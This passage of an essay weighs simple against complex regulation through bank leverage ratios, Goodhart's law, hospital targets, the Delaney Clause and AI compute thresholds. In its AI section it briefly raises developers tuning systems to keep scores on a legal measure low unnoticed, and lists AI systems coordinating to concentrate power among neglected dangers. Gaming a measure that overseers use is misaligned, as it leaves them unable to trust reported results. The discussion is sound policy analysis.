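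This might be acceptable if simple rules always erred on the side of caution, but another simple rule can understate risk. A regulator could subtract expected losses from expected gains across the whole portfolio, which in the example gives a risk of zero. But if the first contract depends on the two-year interest rate and the second on the ten-year rate, the bank loses £20 million when the two-year rate falls by a point and the ten-year rate rises by a point.

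The replacement method regulators chose sorts each currency's interest-rate contracts into three groups: under one year, one to five years, and over five years. Gains in one group only partly offset losses in another. Noss and Murphy approve of this because it reflects the main features of the problem without adding more parameters than anyone can estimate.

Three groups are still very few compared with millions of parameters, so Noss and Murphy's position is closer to Haldane and Madouros's than it first seems. Interest rates move every day, which gives regulators plenty of data on how they move together, whereas banking crises are rare. The example is therefore good evidence that a crude rule can be harmful where better information exists, but weaker evidence about dangers for which there is hardly any information.

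### After the measure becomes a limit

The leverage ratio predicted failures among large banks when most of those outside the United States did not have to meet a leverage limit. A bank with a low ratio had chosen to borrow heavily, which may have been a sign of how it was run. Once regulators set a limit, banks have a reason to meet it as cheaply as they can, so the ratio may become a weaker sign of how they are run. This pattern is known as Goodhart's law.

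Suppose a 3 per cent limit on the leverage ratio were the only rule. Bank B could sell its £50 billion of government bonds and buy company loans, which pay more interest. Its leverage ratio would remain 3 per cent, but its risk-weighted ratio would fall from 12 to 4 per cent. If many banks did the same, most would have similar leverage ratios but very different risks. In line with this, Aikman and colleagues found that the leverage ratio worked less well for the American banks in their sample, which were already subject to a limit.

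Haldane and Madouros recognised this problem and suggested putting the two kinds of requirement on a more equal footing. A risk-weighted limit would require Bank B to raise more capital if it bought the loans, and a leverage limit would protect against mistakes in the weights. They also thought the new international minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent was too low. The largest banks would have needed a ratio above 7 per cent to avoid failure in the crisis, and a limit of about 4 per cent would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms.

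American regulators recently moved further from equal standing. In *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025), the three federal bank regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC) lowered the leverage requirement for the largest banking groups from 1 April 2026. The requirement had been 5 per cent for a group as a whole and 6 per cent for its insured banks. It is now 3 per cent plus half of an existing surcharge based on the group's importance to the financial system, with the addition capped at 1 per cent for the banks. According to Banking Dive, this reduced the capital the groups need by less than 2 per cent, or about $13 billion, but reduced their subsidiary banks' requirement by 28 per cent on average.

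The regulators wanted the leverage limit to be a backstop that seldom determines how much capital a bank needs. When the limit does determine this, they argued, banks have a reason to avoid safe activities with low returns, such as trading US government bonds. Regulators had made an exception even to this very simple ratio during the market turmoil of 2020, when they temporarily let banks leave those bonds out of the calculation.

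Critics replied that banks would use the freed capital for riskier lending or pay it to shareholders, and that a limit which never binds may have no effect. One critic suggested raising the risk-weighted requirements instead, to remove the incentive to take more risk.

Small American banks can skip the risk-weighted calculations if they meet a leverage requirement. Regulators lowered that requirement from 9 to 8 per cent, effective 1 July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies finalize changes to enhance community bank leverage ratio* (2026). Letting small banks rely on the leverage ratio alone is almost the reverse of what Haldane and Madouros's tests would suggest, since the ratio predicted failure better among the largest banks and worse among small ones. Regulators allow it to save small banks work. They also set the requirement much higher than for large banks, so a small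 bank has more capital to cover risks that the ratio misses.

British regulators still defend the leverage ratio on the grounds that risks are poorly understood. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) says risk weights are especially likely to be wrong where there are "complexity, small samples and uncertainties", and notes that banks have been doing more complex and opaque lending. It adds that banks arrange their assets to meet both risk-weighted and leverage requirements as efficiently as possible. Even so, in July 2026 the Bank proposed changes that would lower the leverage ratio required of large British banks by about 0.2 percentage points in total. Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England announces plan to relax bank capital requirements* (2026) reports that some members of the responsible committee worried this would increase borrowing in financial markets.

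This history gives limited support to the idea that simple rules prevail because they work better when risks are poorly understood. After the crisis, regulators added an international leverage limit, but they kept the complicated weights and usually gave them the larger role. A good statistical case for a simple rule is evidently not enough to make it the main one.

### Applying the argument to AI

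AI catastrophes clearly meet one condition of the argument for simple rules, because there are no past cases to estimate from. A formula could combine a model's test results, its developer's security and a dozen other facts into a probability of catastrophe, but nobody could check whether it weighted them correctly. Regulators therefore have good reason to distrust any rule that depends on a precise estimate of that probability.

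But the same lack of data makes it hard to choose a simple rule. Haldane and Madouros could see from the failure of 37 large banks that the leverage ratio was useful. No one can run a similar test on simple measures of AI risk. Haldane and Madouros also say that people need long experience to develop good rules of thumb, and that few bank supervisors had worked through a full crisis cycle. AI regulators have even less experience of the disasters they want to prevent.

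More common harms from AI, such as fraud or bad medical advice from chatbots, produce many cases for regulators to study. Detailed rules based on data may therefore work well for these harms, as the risk weights did for small banks.

Fast change weakens the case for detailed estimates because old data soon become misleading, but it also weakens the case for a fixed number. Aikman and colleagues built all their simulated histories by reshuffling ten-year blocks of the same default records, so the dangers never grew steadily and a fixed charge could not become obsolete. A fixed limit on AI systems could become obsolete if later systems grew more dangerous at the same measured level, because its bias in the formula would then grow every year.

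The bank tests differ most from AI regulation in how firms respond to a rule. Most large banks outside the United States were not trying to meet a leverage limit in 2006, but AI developers would know which measure the law used and could design their systems around it. Aikman and colleagues reply that banks try to exploit every rule, and that regulators can spot this more easily when the rule is simple. This seems right where inspectors can see what a firm has done, but an AI developer may be able to keep its score on the measure low in ways that outsiders don't notice.

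The statistical argument applies to rules that depend on many estimated numbers, not to layered safeguards in general. The chlorine factory can have all three of its safeguards without anyone estimating the probability of each accident, and a regulator who doesn't know what will go wrong has good reason to want them all. Haldane and Madouros themselves wanted experienced supervisors to use more judgement alongside a shorter rulebook, and Aikman and colleagues recommend several simple measures together.

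The argument does count against letting a developer drop a safeguard because its own model estimates that the danger is small. A regulator could prevent this with a floor, a minimum level of protection that no estimate can reduce. But the floor in the bank simulation came from a record of defaults going back to 1920, whereas somebody would have to set a floor for AI by judgement.

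## What simple measures leave out

A leverage ratio ignores how risky a bank's assets are, but regulators know this and can add a second measure. James Scott, the political scientist behind the term "legible", was more concerned with officials who forget what a measure omits, or who change the world to fit it. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) traces several of the twentieth century's worst planning disasters to these habits.

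### Scott's forests

Scott's best-known example is the scientific forestry that officials in Prussia and Saxony developed from the late eighteenth century. A forest gave villagers firewood, grazing, fruit and medicinal plants, but treasury officials mainly wanted to know how much timber they could sell each year. Foresters therefore sorted sample trees into size classes and worked out how much wood a standard tree in each class contained. They then estimated the yield of a whole forest using tables that left out almost everything that did not earn revenue.

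Officials then changed the forest to fit the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows of trees of the same age. Such a forest was easy to count, and a fairly unskilled crew could manage it by following instructions. At first it produced plenty of timber.

Problems appeared in the second generation of trees. The first had grown in rich soil that the old mixed forest had built up, but the new forest did not replenish it. One estimate that Scott quotes puts the loss of production at 20 to 30 per cent. Storms and insects also did more damage where all the trees were alike. Foresters later tried to restore some of what their predecessors had removed, for example by installing nesting boxes for birds. A generation of spruce takes about 80 years to mature, so the foresters' own figures would have looked good for most of a century.

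Villagers lost grazing and firewood, and their knowledge of the old forest became useless. Scott calls such knowledge *metis*, the practical skill that people acquire through long experience in a particular place. Officials find it hard to write down, so they tend to overlook it.

Scott did not think that simplification always ends badly. In his account, the great disasters combined four conditions:

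- The state simplified nature and society in order to administer them.
- Its leaders were "high modernists", with too much confidence that experts could redesign society scientifically.
- It was authoritarian enough to force the design on people.
- Civil society was too weak to resist.

Soviet collective farms and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers in the 1970s met all four of Scott's conditions. Every modern state meets the first, and Scott accepted that vaccination and disaster relief depend on it. A numerical limit on AI in a country with elections, courts and active lobbyists would meet the first and perhaps the second. It might be a bad rule, but people who knew more than its drafters could object. In Scott's terms, even the lobbying that filled the Volcker Rule with exceptions was partly a protection, because some of the lobbyists knew things about bond trading that Congress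 did not.

### Replies to Scott

The political scientist David Laitin praised the book but called its evidence selective. An author who can choose cases from the whole of history will always find some that fit, and Laitin thought Scott had made little attempt to weigh the others. Russell Hardin, another political scientist, disputed Scott's explanation of why collective farming failed. He argued that farmers had too little incentive to work, in which case planners with perfect local knowledge would have failed too. Another reviewer, Ulf Zimmermann, pointed out that many of the schemes replaced social orders that were even worse, and that some improved public health.

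Standard measures can also protect the people officials are counting. In France before the Revolution, the size of a bushel varied from place to place, and a lord who collected rent in grain could gain by using a bigger basket. Many communities asked for uniform measures in their petitions of 1789. The metric system helped the state tax harvests, but it also made it easier for a peasant to prove that a landlord had cheated. Scott tells much of this story himself. It suggests that local knowledge sometimes serves whoever is powerful locally, and that weaker people can appeal to outsiders when outsiders understand the measures.

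### When a measure becomes a target

People react to targets, as banks do to a limit on their leverage ratio. Goodhart's law is that a measure loses value once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it while writing about British attempts to control inflation through the money supply. As quoted in *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), the law is that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes".

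Under Goodhart's law, a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target, because people arrange to stay just below a threshold or neglect whatever isn't counted. A fixed rule can also come to cover different things as technology changes, even when nobody tries to exploit it, and this can do as much damage although it is not strictly Goodhart's law.

### Forty-nine employees

French employers with 50 or more workers have extra duties, including sharing profits with staff and setting up a works council, an elected body that represents employees. In tax data, far more firms report 49 employees than 50.

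*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses this pattern to estimate what the duties cost. The number of firms normally falls along a smooth curve as size increases, but France has a bulge just below 50 employees and fewer larger firms than the curve predicts. The paper calculates from the size of these distortions that the duties cost larger firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. It puts the total loss at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely to offset the burden. Workers lost most, while small firms gained because they could pay lower wages without taking on the duties.

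*Size-dependent regulations* (Gourio and Roys, 2014) fitted a different model to the same break in firm sizes and found a much smaller cost. It estimated that a firm reaching fifty workers faces a one-off cost of about one year of an average employee's salary, plus a payroll tax of only 0.04 per cent. Hiring the fiftieth worker therefore costs roughly twice as much as usual in the first year. That would deter a firm that wants one more person, but probably not one that plans to hire thirty. The paper also estimated that abolishing the duties would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3 per cent, and by far less if new firms could enter the market easily.

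But many of the firms that report 49 employees have more. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated firms' sizes from social security records, which list every employee and are hard for an employer to falsify. The spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared fewer workers than they had rose from about 50 per cent to 70 per cent at the threshold. Under-reporting by one person jumped among firms that actually had 50 employees, by two among those with 51, and so on, which honest mistakes would not explain.

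Firms could do this because the threshold is easy to state but hard to check. The legal headcount adjusts for part-time work, and until 2019 the duties began only after a firm had exceeded the threshold for 12 months out of three years. A union looking for firms without a works council could usually see only each firm's declared size. Tax inspectors had little reason to check that number, because it did not affect the tax bill. The share of firms with a works council therefore jumped from around 25 to 60 per cent when the *declared* size passed 49.

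If the spike comes from firms staying small, the economy loses output but every firm obeys the law. If it comes from misreporting, the economy may lose little, but employees of a firm of 55 go without a council to which they are legally entitled. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022), the working paper behind the brief, finds signs that the threshold has only limited effects on firms' growth, which supports the misreporting explanation. Garicano and colleagues say their estimates hold up when they allow for evasion, so the size of the loss remains in dispute. Without changing the rule, the French state could reduce misreporting by checking declarations against payroll records it already holds.

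### Four hours

From 2001 the British government published annual star ratings for hospitals and other health service organisations in England. It based them on about 50 targets, but a few mattered most, and several of those concerned waiting times. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror", managers who missed the most important targets risked public embarrassment and dismissal.

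Reported performance improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some had managed only 40 per cent in 1999–2000, but by early 2003 even the worst reached nearly 70 per cent. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not use star ratings, so they offer a rough comparison. In March 2003, according to official figures, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for admission to hospital, compared with 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

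Some of the reported improvement was not real. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96 per cent of A&E patients left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of surveyed patients said they had. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but the gap is large.

Other hospitals changed their practices, but the changes did not always help anyone. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which tied up ambulances that other people needed. Another target required hospitals to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, and inspectors found that staff had moved trolleys into hallways and reclassified them as beds.

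The clearest case of effort shifting to what officials count comes from the eye department of a major hospital. The target covered new patients' first appointments but not follow-ups, so the hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

According to Bevan and Hood, an official who sees that a hospital has met its targets cannot tell which of four things has happened:

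- Care is good throughout the hospital.
- The care that officials measure is good, but other care has become unacceptably bad.
- Staff have met the wording of the target and defeated its purpose.
- Staff have altered the data.

Bevan and Hood proposed independent audits of the data, more in-person visits, and some uncertainty about when and how officials would measure performance. Uncertainty makes a target harder to game, but it also removes some of a simple rule's appeal, since managers would no longer know exactly what they had to do.

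In 2006 they could not say how much of the improvement was real. Later evidence suggests that a good deal of it was, at least in A&E. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020) describes research on 2011–13, when hospitals had to deal with 95 per cent of patients within four hours and most did. More than a tenth of all patients left A&E in the last ten minutes before the limit. Hospitals also admitted about 12 per cent more people than they otherwise would have, probably in some cases just to meet the limit. This added £95 to the average cost of treating an affected patient.

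Yet the target shortened the average wait by about 20 minutes, and the share of affected patients who died within a year fell from 9 to 8.7 per cent. IFS estimates that this meant around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 alone, though the researchers had to infer what would have happened without the target. The benefit was greatest for conditions that need fast treatment, such as stroke and sepsis, and the researchers found none for several cancers, as one would expect if shorter waits were saving lives. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), the published version of the research, puts the reduction in waits at 21 minutes.

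Many of the patients in the spike just before four hours really were treated or admitted sooner, although the spike looks much like the one at 49 employees and a critic could easily take it as proof of gaming. Evaluators cannot tell from the shape of the data whether a target has done harm, so they have to measure the outcome separately.

IFS also gives a reason to keep the target crude instead of limiting it to the most urgent conditions. Staff often do not know what is wrong with a patient who has just arrived, so a limit that covers everyone also protects the patient whose stroke nobody has recognised. A narrower target would also tempt hospitals to manipulate diagnoses. Two emergency consultants, Adrian Boyle and Ian Higginson, defended the target on similar practical grounds in an article that Medical Xpress (2017) reported, calling it a simple and well understood measure that kept patients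 moving through the whole system.

### Zero carcinogens

The Delaney Clause, which the US Congress added to food law in 1958, banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. It allowed no amount of such an additive, so regulators did not have to decide how much was safe. Pesticide residues in processed food generally counted as additives if processing concentrated them beyond the level allowed on the raw crop. The National Academies' *Regulating Pesticides in Food* gives the example of benomyl, a fungicide that becomes more concentrated when manufacturers process tomatoes.

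The clause's wording stayed the same while chemists became much better at detecting traces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jar of sauce contains 20 parts per billion of a carcinogenic pesticide. If a laboratory can detect nothing below 1,000 parts per billion, it will find no residue and a regulator will treat the sauce as legal. Once the laboratory can detect one part per billion, the regulator will treat the same sauce as illegal. ACSH, an advocacy group hostile to the clause, complained that zero tolerance had come to mean literally zero (ACSH, 2012). Toxicologists were also finding that more chemicals caused cancer in animals.

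The ban began to keep safer products off the market. According to Resources' *Resolving the Delaney Paradox*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved many older pesticides when scientists wrongly believed that they left no residue or did not cause cancer. To withdraw one, the agency had to prove an "unreasonable risk", which was very difficult. Newer pesticides seemed safer and often left smaller residues, but better tests identified some as possible carcinogens, and the EPA felt the clause prevented it from approving them.

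In 1988 the EPA tried to solve this by accepting residues that posed a negligible risk of cancer. Environmental groups sued, and a court agreed with them that the clause was a total ban. McCubbins and Schwartz call this kind of oversight, where outsiders raise the complaint, a fire alarm. Outsiders could hold the EPA to the clause because it left so little to judgement, but that also meant the EPA could not fix the rule on its own. The agency prepared to cancel approvals for pesticides that left carcinogenic residues, including fungicides that strawberry growers relied on.

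In 1996, Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which replaced the ban for pesticides with a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm" for both raw and processed food. According to EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*, the agency must also consider exposure through drinking water and the combined effect of pesticides that harm the body in the same way. These judgements require far more science than a ban does, and they give companies new grounds for dispute. According to a calculation in *Resources*, a manufacturer that could show its product does harm only above a certain dose might win approval for up to forty times as much residue.

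The simple rule probably protected people less than it appeared to. The National Academies estimated that strict enforcement would remove only about 55 per cent of the cancer risk from the pesticides it studied, because the rest came from foods with no processed form. The environmental writer Donella Meadows thought it "probably just as well" that the rule's "clear, brave language" could no longer mislead people about the safety of their food (Meadows, 1996).

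Congress did not repeal the clause for other additives, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* points out. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration relied on a parallel clause for colourings to withdraw its approval of the dye Red No. 3. The dye causes cancer in male rats by a process that the agency says does not occur in humans. An absolute ban is easier to defend for dyes than for pesticides, because manufacturers add dyes on purpose and can usually replace them. Even a ban that covers some safe dyes therefore does little harm.

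### Problems that leaders cannot recognise

The eye department's failure came to light because staff had filled in incident forms. Some dangers of AI may leave no such record until it is too late. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) divides safety problems by whether company leaders and policymakers can recognise them. Dai counts a model that helps people build biological weapons on demand as a legible problem. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot.

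Dai assumes that leaders are unlikely to release a system while they can see an unsolved problem, and argues that solving visible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve hidden ones. If the hidden problems could be catastrophic, work on visible ones may have little value or even do harm. It would be better to make hidden problems visible, which Dai considers almost as good as solving them.

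Suppose a developer will release a system as soon as it solves a visible problem, which will take four years. Suppose also that researchers have a 10 per cent chance each year of solving a hidden problem. The chance that the hidden problem remains at release is 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. If extra researchers solve the visible problem in two years, that chance rises to 0.9², or 81 per cent. If somebody convinced the developer that the hidden problem was real, the developer would wait until both were solved.

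The argument fails if leaders would not wait. If the developer in the example planned to release the system after two years regardless, the hidden problem would remain in 81 per cent of cases anyway, and solving the visible one would only remove a danger. Several people who replied to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* thought this more realistic. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Dai answered that the argument still applies to any problem that does hold up a release. This answer preserves the argument but narrows it considerably, because there may be few such problems.

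Another objection is that researchers may have to solve visible problems before they can make progress on hidden ones. Dai attributes a version of this to Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. In this version, making today's models behave well may teach researchers what they need to know to control much more capable ones. Dai replied by asking whether still more obscure problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. One commenter added that a problem is often easiest to study once people can demonstrate it in an experiment, which is also when it becomes legible. If so, avoiding legible problems would mean avoiding the ones on which researchers can make the most progress.

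Neglected dangers are also hard to tell from unimportant ones. A commenter suspected that many obscure problems are obscure for good reason, and that Dai's advice could draw scarce researchers away from urgent work. Dai first declined to give examples, saying readers would dismiss them, but later published a list in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. It includes the possibilities that AI systems which coordinate very well will concentrate wealth and power, and that people will rely on AI systems for safety research before those systems can reason well about philosophy.

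Dai's concern applies to regulation too. If a law lets a developer release any model that passes a fixed list of tests, the developer has good reason to work on the tests but little reason to look for dangers the tests miss. Officials could also ask for other evidence, such as incident reports from staff. That would help with dangers somebody has noticed, but not with those nobody yet understands. Dai doubts that even the greatest plausible effort could explain every problem on the list to the people who matter, and suggests that future AI advisers might be easier to convince.

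## Training compute as the dividing line in AI law

Before lawmakers can require safety tests or incident reports, they have to decide which developers must provide them. The most common way to decide is a compute threshold, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. If the law instead covered dangerous models, developers and regulators might argue for months about which models qualify.

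### Estimating the number

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, by adjusting its parameters. A standard estimate of the work involved is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but only about a third of the 10²⁶ that American states use. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was roughly this size.

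Someone with access to the computers' records can check the estimate another way. Suppose the developer used 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they averaged 40 per cent of that speed. Together they would do 6.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, and the training run would take about 65 days. If the records showed 130 days, an inspector would have good reason to ask what else the chips had been used for.

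Outsiders without those records may estimate training compute very inaccurately. Many developers no longer publish the size of their models or training data. Some models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only the parameters used. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, an estimate based on the total will be 25 times too high.

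Lawmakers also have to specify which operations count. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later improves it with another 3 × 10²⁵. Only the total exceeds 10²⁶. California's law counts both amounts because it includes later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) and other material modifications. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also includes computation used to generate artificial training data.

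If a different company does the later training, someone must decide which company is responsible for the result. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the second company generally counts as the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The AI Act sets out a compute threshold in one line, but Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) needed a full-length study for the Commission's research centre, *Training Compute Thresholds*, to work out how to define, measure and update it.

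### How 10²⁶ spread

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Companies training models above it had to tell the federal government about their plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. No model on the market had reached the threshold at the time. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, after Donald Trump had revoked the order.

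The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, finds no strong technical basis for the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but policymakers have kept using it. The Biden administration used it again in a January 2025 rule on exporting AI models, which the Trump administration later dropped. In California, a 2024 bill, SB 1047, combined it with a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill but in 2025 signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold.

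New York's RAISE Act originally had its own conditions, including a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. In March 2026 the state replaced them with California's wording. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) call the remaining differences between the two laws "minor but meaningful" and consider the convergence more important. Illinois adopted the same definition a few months later.

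| Law | Line | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, which a developer can contest | Model testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties began in August 2025, fines possible from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency reports and incident reports; larger companies also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
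| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Begins January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Published safety frameworks with yearly independent audits | Begins January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

This history fits two of the explanations for simple rules discussed above. Posner argued that legislatures mostly imitate earlier law, and Schelling argued that people settle on whatever option already stands out. A state that chose 7 × 10²⁵ would have had to defend its figure, and companies would have had to check their models against two definitions. Public understanding is a less likely explanation, because very few voters could say how much computing 10²⁶ operations is.

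The EU's threshold leaves more room for judgement. It mainly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case about a model's risk. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can try to show that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if other evidence suggests that it is just as capable.

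### What developers owe once they cross it

California's SB 53 tests both training compute and revenue. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a developer that meets only the compute threshold must publish a fairly short transparency report. A developer that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The National Law Review describes these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

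Developers above the compute threshold have to explain whether and how they assess and reduce the risks, but the bill did not prescribe what a framework must contain, so they largely decide what to say. In *Regulating the Frontier*, a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in the states and internationally, that developers should be required to publish safety frameworks and put them into practice.

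The states readily copied one another's compute threshold but disagreed over how much to demand of the companies above it. Illinois demanded the most. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes how the state required yearly outside audits to confirm that companies follow their own frameworks. New York had planned a similar requirement but removed it during months of negotiation in which the industry was heavily involved. The technology lobby also fought the Illinois bill, although Anthropic and OpenAI did not join in.

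There has been little time for enforcement. The New York and Illinois duties have not begun. In California the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. That would deter a small company but is a minor expense for one that spends billions of dollars a year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), by a group of researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. It lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still has to make.

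A precise compute threshold doesn't clarify the duties that apply above it, and the EU's experience suggests that disputes will mostly be about those duties rather than the threshold. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, discusses two incidents in May and June 2026, one involving the software service RubyGems and the other an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, and has not said whether it reported the other to the EU's AI Office. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law requires companies to report may be part of the reason.

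### The case for compute in 2024

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the fullest case for the threshold in 2024, in a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argued that compute was the best available measure for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny. Models trained with more compute had generally been more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers can calculate the amount of compute before training begins, when there is no model to test yet, and regulators can check it against the records of whoever supplied the computers.

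Their argument about cost mattered most politically. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold exempts small companies and universities without anyone having to examine them, and the companies that can pay for such runs can also afford to write a safety report. With the chips in the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million.

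Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds in a similar way after Newsom's veto. Newsom had asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computation or on a system's actual risks. Transformer replied that thresholds are the best tool for reducing the burden of regulation. As in the earlier example of 2,000 companies, a threshold makes it easy for a developer to find out whether the law applies.

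Heim and Koessler proposed compute as a first filter, after which regulators would examine the model itself. They did not want to use compute to determine which safety measures a developer must take. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, adds a reason to use a filter that does not depend on known dangers. More capable models are likely to have some harmful abilities that nobody has yet observed, and a list of dangerous abilities would miss them.

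The lack of a natural boundary at 10²⁶ operations is a weaker objection to the threshold than it seems. Commenting on the California report, LawAI said that most characteristics vary continuously and that governments draw numerical lines in every other field anyway. An age limit of sixty for pilots, for example, doesn't imply that pilots suddenly become unsafe at that age. The objection should depend on how many cases the threshold misclassifies.

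### The case against

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that governments were relying too much on the assumption that bigger models are more dangerous. Her reason was that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

One of Hooker's examples was Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the standard formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens), and training Llama took about a fifth of that, or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP (8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens). Llama performed better because of better data and training methods, which a compute threshold does not measure.

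Hooker wanted thresholds to be updated as the field changed and used as part of a broader risk assessment. This position is closer to Heim and Koessler's than the titles of the two papers suggest. Neither side thought compute could show whether a model was safe, but they disagreed about whether it was accurate enough for choosing which models regulators should examine.

Where to set the threshold depends on which kind of mistake matters more. If it catches a harmless model, regulators can discover this at the next stage and leave the developer alone, but they may never examine a dangerous model that it misses. A threshold that only triggers further examination should therefore be fairly low, provided the first duties are cheap to meet. The EU's rules fit this reasoning better than the American ones because they set a lower threshold and give developers a way to seek an exemption. But the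 EU attaches substantial duties to its threshold, so a developer with a harmless model may still face a costly argument.

### Why the line needs to move in two directions

Since 2024, compute has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. That year, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 23 (2⁴·⁵) in three years, so a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ in late 2026, below even the EU's threshold. The estimate is rough and covers only the years up to 2023, but a much slower rate would still make a fixed threshold outdated within a few years.

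The other change is that models now do more of their computation after training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the thresholds in the EU law and the revoked American order don't account for this. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 400-billion-parameter model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before answering uses 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A billion such answers would take 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train the model. Much of the model's usefulness on hard problems may come from that reasoning, but its legal status depends only on training. Ansari still considers thresholds useful for identifying models that might be highly capable, but not sufficient to govern how people use them.

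Lawmakers set the compute thresholds to cover a handful of models, but more models are crossing them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

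These trends call for opposite changes to the threshold. A threshold meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger should fall, because developers need less compute to reach that level each year, while one meant to cover only the few most advanced developers should rise as their training runs grow. Lawmakers have seldom said which they want. In 2023 they had little reason to, because a threshold set for either aim would have covered almost the same companies.

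The EU can adjust its compute threshold more easily than California can. The Commission can change the threshold itself, and the AI Act requires it to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year but can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. A developer planning next year's training run may prefer California's arrangement, because the threshold is unlikely to change at short notice.

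### The dispute over 10²⁵

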